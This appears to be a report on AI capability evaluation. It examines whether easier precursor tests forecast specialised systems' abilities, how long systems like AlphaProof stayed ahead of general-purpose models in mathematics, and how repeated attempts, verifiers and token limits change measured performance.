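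Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in 2025, applies principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum, called the first component, accounted for about half of the variation. All of its main weights were positive, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark to 0.30 for a set of science questions, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

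A second component was weaker and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it tended to do relatively well on agentic tasks and relatively poorly on vision and advanced mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Many models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch AI estimated them from similar models, which may make the results look more uniform than they are.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger common factor, which accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. The figure for people taking intelligence tests is typically 40–60%. When he split the models by release date and used four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in the year to March 2024 to 64% from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering had arrived. This might mean that precursor tests are getting less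 reliable for the newest models. But Krakauer acknowledges that the later group, with only four models, is too small to confirm the change. By then, models were also scoring near the maximum on several of the benchmarks, which leaves little variation to correlate.

The correlations are high partly because the sample runs from 2019 to 2025. The late models do much better than the early ones on nearly every test, so scores on almost any two tests will be correlated.

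High correlations between whole benchmarks can also hide disagreement about single questions. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of word puzzles, more than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", but models missed them over 92% of the time. In *The Shared Word* (2026), which used Dutch word puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had got wrong.

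Tasks that are hard for people are more reliably hard for some models than for others. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared people and small models on deliberately confusing computer code. The correlation between human and machine accuracy was 0.30 to 0.47 for models trained to reason and close to zero for the others. A precursor test with a handful of questions could easily mislead an evaluator, even about a general-purpose model.

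### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI's analysis describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers invest in all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

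The difference matters a great deal for precursor tests. If the deep explanation is right, a developer would struggle to build a model with the hard skill but not the easier ones, whereas under the contingent explanation, a developer could do so simply by not training it in the easier ones. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, fits the contingent explanation. Epoch AI also sees slight evidence for it in the Claude models, which were excellent at agentic coding but not at advanced mathematics.

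One way to investigate is to train a model on a single subject and see what happens to its other skills. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems. They trained another to imitate correct solutions to the same problems by a larger model. Some of the results, in percent, were:

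| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Recognising fabrications (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Both copies became far better at mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved its other skills, while the copy trained by imitation lost several of them. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern among more than 20 existing models.

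Some of the apparent transfer may come from learning to format answers. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes small models trained to find counterexamples. On a standard mathematics test, the score rose from 13% to 55% after an imitation stage, largely because the original model had ignored the required answer format. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65%, and this later gain is better evidence that the skill carried over.

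Some subjects may transfer better than mathematics. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one of six subjects at a time. Training on questions about tables raised accuracy on simulation tasks by 14.6 percentage points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised it by 5.0. Mathematics was among the subjects that helped the others least. Training on a random mix of all six gave better results in every subject than training on any one of them.

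Training with a verifier, a program that checks answers, helps less with skills that no program can check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that such training soon stopped improving performance on open-ended tasks. Training on ordinary chat requests, with another model grading the answers, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier did. Heavy use of verifiers could therefore widen the gap between the skills that programs can check and the rest.

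All of these experiments began with a model that already had broad skills. They suggest that a general-purpose model specialised through reinforcement learning would still pass most of the easier tests. A model specialised through imitation might fail tests it used to pass, even as its hard skill improves. A model trained from scratch on one subject, like AlphaGeometry's, may never have had the easier skills. An evaluator therefore needs to know how a system was trained before drawing conclusions from a failed precursor test. The experiments also used fairly small models and modest amounts of training. Results could be more lopsided with much heavier training on one subject.

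### Warning signs outside the test results

A defender of early warnings can reply that the work of building narrow systems provides other warning signs. Before a narrow system can surpass experts, somebody usually has to build a verifier, assemble a large dataset or pay for a dedicated training effort. AlphaProof needed all three. Its main training phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days, and Hubert and colleagues think most academic groups could not afford this kind of training. AlphaGeometry's language model was small, but generating its training data also took a lot of computing.

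These signs are real and don't depend on any order in which skills appear, but most of them are visible only to the developer. Anyone could see that Lean existed and that several groups were building provers. The public learned of Google DeepMind's 80 million practice problems only when the company chose to describe them. The visible signs are also ambiguous, since people build proof checkers and protein databases for many harmless reasons.

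The notice can also be very short. The molecular-structure model Boltz-1 took only four months to build, and applying AlphaEvolve to a new subject requires a new verifier but no new training. The reply is therefore strongest for large, expensive projects like AlphaProof and weakest for systems assembled from existing parts.

### Which precursor tests survive

Easier tests remain informative about general-purpose models as long as developers keep training those models on many subjects at once. The tests should contain many questions, because a capable model can fail individual questions that people find easy. However, the evidence that easier tests remain informative is a correlation, which could weaken if developers concentrate on the skills that verifiers reward.

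A general test can't give early warning of a narrow system's abilities, but an easier test in the same subject and format can. AlphaProof's developers would have had an early warning from school-level problems written in Lean, but not from a mathematics quiz in English. The test also has to cover each branch of the subject separately.

The most dependable precursors follow from how a system works. AlphaProof can't prove anything unless it can write tactics that Lean accepts, no matter how much it trains or searches. A requirement like this gives an evaluator the causal link that Pistillo and Stix ask for. But it applies only to systems with the same design, so the evaluator has to know the design first.

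When evaluators can't find such a requirement, they can instead test the hard skill itself on a harmless task, as the US government's "peaceful proxy" evaluations do for biological AI models. This avoids assuming which skill comes first, but a system that passes may already be able to do the dangerous task.

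## How long specialised systems stay ahead of general-purpose models

The case for testing only general-purpose models weakens the longer specialised systems stay ahead of them. Mathematics has the best record of how long these leads last, because both kinds of system have tried the same problems on known dates.

Systems in these comparisons are specialised in one of two ways. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof's network specifically to write proofs in Lean. Other systems use a general-purpose model inside a workflow that people designed for theorem proving, with separate parts for planning, proving and judging. A better general-purpose model can make a specially trained network obsolete and still perform better inside a specialised workflow than on its own.

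### The olympiad from 2024 to 2026

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 of 42 points on the IMO problems of July 2024, one point short of gold. A year later a general-purpose model did better. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. It read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours, whereas the 2024 systems had needed people to translate the problems and up to three days to solve them.

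OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) describes both companies' models as general-purpose reasoning models. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the programmer Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the result did not come from a "narrow, task-specific methodology".

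Google's model was a language model and not a dedicated prover, but the company had prepared it for this kind of problem. Luong and Lockhart write that Google gave it extra reinforcement learning on data that included theorem proving, access to a selection of good solutions to other problems, and general tips for the IMO in its instructions.

IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions by the criteria they use for students. Their grading confirms that the proofs were correct, but not how the model produced them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisation "cannot validate the methods". The IMO could not check how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped.

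At the IMO, the specialised systems of 2024 stayed ahead for at most a year. Their lead may have been a little shorter, since the contest takes place only once a year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that no model did well at first on the United States olympiad of March 2025, but that Deep Think later solved one of its harder problems. Epoch AI thinks earlier models already had much of the necessary ability. If general-purpose models caught up between March and July 2025, the lead lasted roughly eight to twelve months.

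Specialised systems had also improved by then. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the provers Aristotle and Seed-Prover reached the equivalent of a gold medal on the same 2025 problems. General-purpose models had therefore overtaken the specialised systems of 2024 but only matched those of 2025.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies reported perfect scores at the maths Olympiad. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) identifies them as Huawei, with its system Celia, and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), with its language model dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) credits the achievement to Xiaohongshu.

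Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. *Premieră mondială* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, reports that Huawei's solutions were also officially graded. It adds that the answers behind a more widely shared claim were not. Deedy Das, an investor, had given the problems to four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 points for each. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude had graded those answers.

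Proofs in Lean give better evidence, because anyone can check them without trusting a grader. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose models with a simple harness for working in Lean, also called h1. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six of the 2026 problems for about $8 each, and Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro proved all six for about $54 each. AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom Math, also proved all six. Since all three systems got full marks, the contest can no longer show whether specialised or general-purpose systems are ahead.

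### AlphaProof Nexus and its four agents

Specialised and general-purpose systems still differ in how well they perform on research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., May 2026) introduced AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind framework for attempting open problems in Lean. The framework uses Lean's placeholder for unfinished steps. A file with placeholders, which Tsoukalas and colleagues call a proof sketch, still compiles, so a model can set out the main steps of a proof and fill them in later.

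They built four agents:

- **The plain loop.** Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a sketch, Lean checks it, and any error message guides the next edit. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model writes down what it has learned and starts a new session from the latest sketch. Several copies can run at once, but they share nothing.
- **The loop with AlphaProof.** The model can also send an unfinished step to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. A disproof is useful because it tells the model that its plan contains a false claim.
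- **The evolutionary agent.** Copies of the loop share a database of sketches, an idea taken from AlphaEvolve. Lean can't score an unfinished proof, so a cheaper model compares sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The comparisons give each sketch an Elo rating, like a chess player's, and the search uses these ratings to choose which sketches to develop.
- **The full agent.** This combines the shared database with access to AlphaProof.

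One of the full agent's successes was a problem from 1996, number 125 in an online catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It concerns the sums made by adding a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 to a number that uses only those digits in base 4. For example, 7 is such a sum because it equals 3 + 4, and 3 is written "10" in base 3 while 4 is written "10" in base 4.

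The question is whether the sums make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to *N*, however large *N* becomes. The agent guessed that they don't and divided the proof into four claims. AlphaProof proved three of them but failed on the last, which contained the main difficulty. Gemini then broke that claim into smaller ones, using the fact that some powers of 3 are close to powers of 4. AlphaProof proved all of these, which completed the proof.

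Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős problems that people had written in Lean at the time. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. Computing cost a few hundred dollars per problem, but the cost of the nine solutions leaves out the money spent on the other 344 problems. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on sequences such as the prime numbers.

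### What the specialised parts contributed

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested the simpler agents on the nine solved Erdős problems, and the plain loop solved all nine. The full agent cost a fifth to a half as much as the agents without evolution on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, and the plain loop also solved none when it used two smaller Gemini models.

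This comparison was somewhat unfair to the plain loop, which could at best tie because the comparison included only problems the full agent had already solved. Nobody ran the plain loop on the other 344. But the plain loop had 100 separate attempts at each problem, while the full agent had ten, each using ten cooperating copies.

AlphaProof solved none of the nine problems, but Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it in tree-search mode, apparently without the test-time training that had helped it on olympiad problems. With that training, it might have solved some of them. Even so, the result is the reverse of the situation in 2024, when AlphaProof could solve formal problems that general-purpose models could not.

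The researchers had not expected the simple loop to do so well. When they planned the project, simple loops performed poorly on competition problems, so they built a more elaborate agent. They attribute the simple loop's improvement partly to better language models and partly to feedback from Lean, and they expect the elaborate agent's remaining advantage to shrink.

These results also put a rough upper limit of 19 months on AlphaProof's lead in Lean on problems of this kind. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, 19 months after AlphaProof's olympiad result, and an earlier general-purpose model may already have been good enough.

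### The same conjectures with simpler tools

In *OEIS OPEN*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 integer-sequence conjectures to models from three companies. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, so the test came from outside Google DeepMind. Each model had a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed its remaining budget, and could use Lean and ordinary mathematical software. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture.

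With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492, or 30%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. AlphaProof Nexus had settled 9%. When Adamczewski rechecked Opus 4.8's proofs with a second program, the total fell to 144.

The successes cost an average of $6 for GPT-5.5, $9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and $10 for Opus 4.8, and none cost more than $47. The Nexus team estimated that its own successes cost about $10 on average. Failures cost more, because a model that can't settle a conjecture usually runs until it has used its budget. If each of Opus 4.8's 345 failures used the full $50, its whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 for each conjecture settled.

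Adamczewski also tried a random sample of 100 conjectures, with a spending limit of $200 each. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 44 successes. The success rate rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear sign of levelling off. If that trend continued, reaching 54% would cost about $2,000 per conjecture.

Some runs had access to 476,000 mathematics papers, and others used a more elaborate agent with a to-do list, a lasting memory and the ability to delegate work. Neither change improved the results on this sample.

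Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that the models run without the Nexus workflow were newer, so the gap between 147 and 44 does not show that elaborate workflows are useless or harmful. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic released Opus 4.8 a month after that. The newer models might have done even better inside the workflow.

The two totals also differ in how carefully people checked the conjectures. An AI system had translated them into Lean, and a bad translation can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. People reviewed the 44 conjectures that Nexus proved and found the translations sound. Adamczewski used all 492 translations as they were, so some of the 147 may not settle the question the mathematician meant to ask.

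The two totals also don't show that the systems outperform specialists who have worked hard on a problem. Gemini chose the conjectures partly because they looked suitable for automated proof, and it left out famous ones. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia entry for the sequence lists no links or references. Adamczewski thinks most of the conjectures had received little attention.

### Comparisons with the same model

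Measuring what a workflow adds requires running the same model with and without it. Moalla and colleagues at Meta did this in October 2026. In their h1 setup, the model edits a Lean file and gets feedback after every edit. It can also search Lean's library and test fragments of a proof. When the model submits a proof, a separate program checks it. If the proof fails, a language model summarises the progress and mistakes, and work continues until a proof passes or the money runs out. h1 has no instructions to plan, divide the problem or call a specialised prover.

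The table compares h1 with specialised workflows that used the same general-purpose model. PutnamBench consists of undergraduate competition problems. FC100-solved contains 100 research problems with known solutions, sampled from the *Formal Conjectures* collection, and FormalQualBench contains theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams.

| Problems | Model | Specialised workflow | h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
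| 5 Erdős problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% success, $317 per success (full AlphaProof Nexus) | 82.5% success, $121 per success |
| PutnamBench, 672 problems | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 597 solved, about $1.47 per problem (Goedel-Architect, four attempts) | 598 solved, about $1.08 per problem (one attempt) |
| FC100-solved, 100 problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66 solved, $100 limit per problem (Google DeepMind's prover agent) | 66 solved, $25 limit per problem |
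| FormalQualBench, 23 theorems | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 solved, $118 per success (MerLean) | 9 solved, $44 per success |

On the Erdős problems, a single long attempt with h1 also did better than three attempts with Nexus's plain loop, succeeding 82.5% of the time at $121 per success, compared with 75.4% at $191. These costs exclude failed searches. When Moalla and colleagues included them, h1's cost per success rose to $138.

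The FC100-solved comparison assumes that Google DeepMind's prover agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind did not name the model, so Moalla and colleagues inferred it. With a limit of $150 instead of $25, h1 solved 73 of the problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 78 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Erdős row leaves out a sixth problem, number 125, which the full Nexus agent had solved. All 16 of h1's attempts at it ended because Lean ran out of time. In their comparisons across 707 problems, Moalla and colleagues found only one other problem that a specialised workflow solved and h1 did not, and h1 solved that one when they switched to GPT-5.6 Sol. By late 2026, specialised workflows had only a small advantage left in Lean.

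General-purpose models also beat systems with specially trained networks. AlphaProof had solved 50 of the FC100-solved problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model that anyone can download, matched that in h1 with a limit of about $0.30 per problem, and went on to solve 64 at an average cost of $4.89. On FATE-X, a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43, while Leanstral 1.5, a model trained for Lean, solved 34.

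Part of this advantage may come from proofs that a general-purpose model saw in training. The FC100-solved problems already have proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so the model might only have to translate some of them into Lean. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this effect. It is less likely to affect the Erdős comparison, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro three months before Tsoukalas and colleagues published their solutions.

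h1 also retains some human design. Moalla and colleagues chose its tools and wrote detailed instructions, including one telling the model not to give up on a problem just because it is open. Their results suggest that a general-purpose model needs good access to the verifier more than a prescribed way of finding proofs.

### Whether the result extends to AlphaEvolve

These comparisons are about proofs, whereas AlphaEvolve improves scored programs. Nexus's evolutionary agent borrowed AlphaEvolve's shared database, but it had to rely on another model's ratings of how promising the sketches looked. If those ratings are poor, the search budget goes to the wrong sketches. AlphaEvolve's verifier measures each program directly, so evolution might help more with programs than with proofs.

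A simple loop may also do well at improving programs, because a modern agent can run a program, read its score, and revise it many times in one session. It can also keep several versions and return to an old one without a database to enforce this. A fair test would give both methods the same model, starting program, verifier and budget. It would also need many separate runs, since a single lucky run can set a record.

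The open system CodeEvolve also uses evolution, so it can't show whether a simpler method would be enough. The Lean results are a reason to doubt that code evolution keeps a large advantage with newer models, but they don't measure that advantage.

### Where specialised models still lead

General-purpose models may find it unusually easy to catch up in mathematics. Proofs and Lean's error messages are both text. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including mathematics and code, and AI companies have worked hard to improve them at both. In several other fields, specialised models have stayed ahead for much longer.

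Board games have the longest record. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and a decade later dedicated programs are still the strongest players of both Go and chess. A chess engine can examine millions of positions a second, while a language model that reasons in words takes far longer to consider each one. Even extensive knowledge of chess doesn't make up for this, because a single oversight can lose the game.

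AlphaFold's main breakthrough in predicting protein structures came in 2020. Models like it learn from protein sequences paired with structures measured in the laboratory, and they predict the three-dimensional position of each atom. Their networks have parts designed to handle distances and shapes. General-purpose models can discuss a protein in words, but an agent that needs an accurate structure normally runs one of these specialised programs.

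Genome models such as Evo 2 learn from DNA, which can be written as a sequence of letters, like text. But a language model's training data contains comparatively little DNA, and written descriptions of genomes capture few of the patterns that matter in them. A chat assistant asked to continue a stretch of DNA might copy the format without having learned the patterns that a genome model learns.

Weather forecasting is even further removed from text. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, which it introduced in 2023, on about four decades of weather records. The model uses the temperature, wind and pressure at points across the globe to predict the same quantities six hours later, then repeats the step to forecast up to ten days ahead. A general-purpose model can explain a forecast, but making one by writing out millions of numbers as text would be very inefficient.

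In each of these fields, the specialised model works with data other than ordinary text, and often has a network designed for that data or runs much faster than a language model could. AlphaProof's advantage was less secure because its moves were lines of code, which a language model could also write. General-purpose models might still catch up in the other fields if companies trained them on proteins or weather records as well as text. ESM3 and AlphaFold show that a network can learn the necessary patterns, so general-purpose models may be held back more by companies' choices about what training to fund than by any limit on what a large model can learn.

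These cases are weaker evidence than the results in Lean because they rest mainly on how the models work and how people use them, rather than on tests with matched tasks and budgets. They make a lead of several years plausible in some fields, but they can't show how long the next specialised model will stay ahead.

### What the lead means for testing only general-purpose models

In mathematics, a company that tested only general-purpose models would have missed what AlphaProof could do in 2024 and found a similar level of ability about a year later. By 2026 general-purpose models were more important to test, since AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine Erdős problems that a plain loop with Gemini solved. This supports concentrating tests on general-purpose models in fields like mathematics, if a delay of up to a year is acceptable.

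Whether the lead is acceptable depends on who can use the specialised system in the meantime. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's olympiad result in 2024 but did not release the system, so few people could have misused it. If anyone can download a specialised model, people can misuse it for as long as the lead lasts. Keeping the model private may not prevent this for the full year either, because outsiders may build an open equivalent within months, as students did with Boltz-1.

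A lead of several years would make the policy much harder to defend. A company that had waited since 2020 for its chat assistant to predict protein structures as well as AlphaFold would still be waiting, and it would have learned almost nothing about the risks of structure prediction from the assistant's predictions. Most supporters of separate assessments worry mainly about biology, where AI models resemble AlphaFold more than they resemble AlphaProof.

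Agents also shorten the delay, because a general-purpose model doesn't have to match a specialist that it can run. When Gemini sent unfinished steps to AlphaProof, it immediately gained AlphaProof's abilities. Similarly, an agent with access to a protein model can produce structures that its own network could not predict, which is a reason to test agents with such tools attached.

The companies' own precautions could also lengthen a specialised system's lead. Google trained Gemini on theorem proving to improve its mathematics, but a company worried about biological weapons may remove dangerous biology from its training data. Its general-purpose model might then never catch up with a specialised biological model whose developers kept that data, and the general-purpose model's good test results would provide no information about the specialised one.

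## How much search and a verifier add to the same model

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nine Erdős problems in a plain loop that gave it 100 separate attempts at each problem, with Lean checking its work throughout. An evaluator who had asked the same model for each proof once, in an ordinary chat, might have recorded nine failures. Testing a model alone reliably predicts how it performs in a verifier loop only if the loop adds little. A loop always adds attempts, and some loops also let the model learn from failed ones.

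### The chance of one success in many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

AI researchers call this quantity pass@k. If *p* is 0.1%, it grows as follows:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
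| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

An evaluator who tests this model once will almost certainly record a failure. With *p* = 1%, even 100 attempts will all fail about 37% of the time, yet the model is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that for agents, too, a sample with no successes doesn't mean the true probability of success is zero.

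### Why real gains are smaller than the formula predicts

One reason is that a model's attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for this. If *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts, then *k* attempts are worth only about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 1,000 attempts are worth about 91. For a model with *p* = 0.1%, the chance of at least one success then falls from 63% to about 9%.

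The other reason is that *p* differs from problem to problem, and on many problems it is close to zero. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems on average with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If *p* had been 0.02% on every problem, the formula would have predicted 86%.

A simple mixture of problems would roughly produce both figures. Suppose *p* is 0.3% on 7% of the problems and zero on the rest. The average is then about 0.02%, and 10,000 attempts solve almost all of the 7% and nothing else. The true distribution is surely less simple. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of that chance across a set of problems falls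 much more slowly, because the set usually contains many problems with a tiny *p*. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts.

Extra attempts also help much less without a verifier. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts at each problem in a mathematics set from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they chose one answer per problem by majority vote or with another model's ratings, the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

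Few evaluators can run 10,000 attempts at every problem. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast the result from a much smaller sample. The method estimates how *p* varies across the problems, then averages the formula over that distribution. It also allocates more of the sampled attempts to the hardest problems, which matter most when the number of attempts is large. Its forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of actually running 10,000 attempts per problem.

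This would let an evaluator adjust the result of a small test to account for repeated attempts, but only if *p* stays fixed. Kazdan and colleagues exclude systems that revise their answers after feedback. AlphaEvolve does this in every cycle, so the formula may underestimate what such a system can achieve.

### Cheap and expensive models inside AlphaEvolve

Georgiev and colleagues compared two language models as AlphaEvolve's generator. The cheaper one cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. They ran most of the comparison on an autocorrelation problem, where the goal is to minimize the largest overlap between a function and a shifted mirror image of itself.

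The expensive model made better suggestions, and the cheap one needed about twice as many calls. If the calls were of similar length, the cheap model still cost only about a tenth as much. The least expensive way to beat the published bound was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in model fees.

The cheap model did worse on Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets. For every point in the grid, a Nikodym set must contain all of some line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. This problem is harder, and the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. More search made up for a weaker model on one problem but not on the other, so an evaluator can't apply a single correction for search to every task.

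Runs that used only the expensive model sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that different models propose different approaches, so a weaker model can add useful variety. This fits the general pattern that repeated attempts help more when they are less correlated.

### Small open models that learn during the search

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) built ThetaEvolve, an open system that works like AlphaEvolve but can also train its language model by reinforcement learning during the search. They used a model with 8 billion parameters that anyone can download.

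One task was to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The small model reached 2.63598308, compared with 2.63586276 for AlphaEvolve and 2.63598283 for ShinkaEvolve, a similar system that used six commercial models. The lead over ShinkaEvolve is 0.00000025, and a newer version of AlphaEvolve is listed at 2.635983 in a later comparison, which is a tie to six decimal places. Even without extra training, the small model beat AlphaEvolve's original score, so search was enough to reach that level.

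Wang and colleagues also report a record of 1.503133 on the autocorrelation problem, where lower is better, against AlphaEvolve's 1.503164. But they started from AlphaEvolve's solution. Without it, their model reached 1.5068, which still beat the best human result of about 1.5097.

AlphaProof's published results don't show how much of its improvement on hard problems came from test-time training and how much from extra computing. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) separated the two more clearly in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. Their method, TTT-Discover, makes 512 attempts at a problem, trains the model on the results, and repeats this 50 times. Most attempts start from an earlier solution, usually one of the better ones. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, and a run cost around $500. For comparison, they gave the same model the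 same total of 25,600 attempts, but with no training and no reuse of earlier solutions.

| Task | Best human result | 25,600 separate attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.38093 | 0.38091 | 0.38088 |
| Autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.5097 | 1.5100 | 1.5029 |
| Program for an Nvidia H100 chip, running time in microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
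| Programming contest, geometry (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Programming contest, scheduling (higher is better) | 847.7 million | 772.4 million | 848.4 million |

Separate attempts were enough to beat the best human result on the Erdős problem. On the chip program, their best result was about four times slower than the best human program, while TTT-Discover's was 15% faster than the human program.

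Yuksekgonul and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed to the chip program. In these runs, the full method reached 1,203 microseconds and was the only version to beat the human record. The best program took 2,061 microseconds when the model reused earlier solutions without training, and 5,274 when it trained without reusing them, which was hardly better than separate attempts.

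TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve on a second autocorrelation problem, only tied the record for packing circles, and showed no significant advantage over the best human entry in another chip-programming contest. It works only on problems with a graded score, so it couldn't learn from Lean's pass-or-fail proof checks.

The contests come closer to a direct comparison with specialists than published records do, although TTT-Discover entered after the contests had ended. In the geometry contest, it also started from another AI system's program that would have come fifth.

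### How evaluators elicit a model's abilities

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may process, how many steps it may take or how long it may run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how much these limits affect the results.

In their main experiment, they gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models five runs at each task under each of two conditions. The models had a command line and Python for tasks that needed them. When a run became too long for a model's memory, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers in a run. Under one condition it learned whether each answer was right, as it would from a verifier, and under the other it didn't. This table shows the average gain from raising the token limit above the usual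 level:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
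| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on them varied widely between models. On the two software tests, the usual limits were already high, which partly explains the small gains.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting models submit more than one answer raised the success rate by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 92% to 100% of runs without feedback ended because the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row.

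Splitting a fixed budget across ten short runs instead of one long one raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. The benefit was generally smaller for newer models, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. The formula for independent attempts may matter less for new models than for those Brown and colleagues tested in 2024, because new models can use the same computing more effectively by continuing a single attempt.

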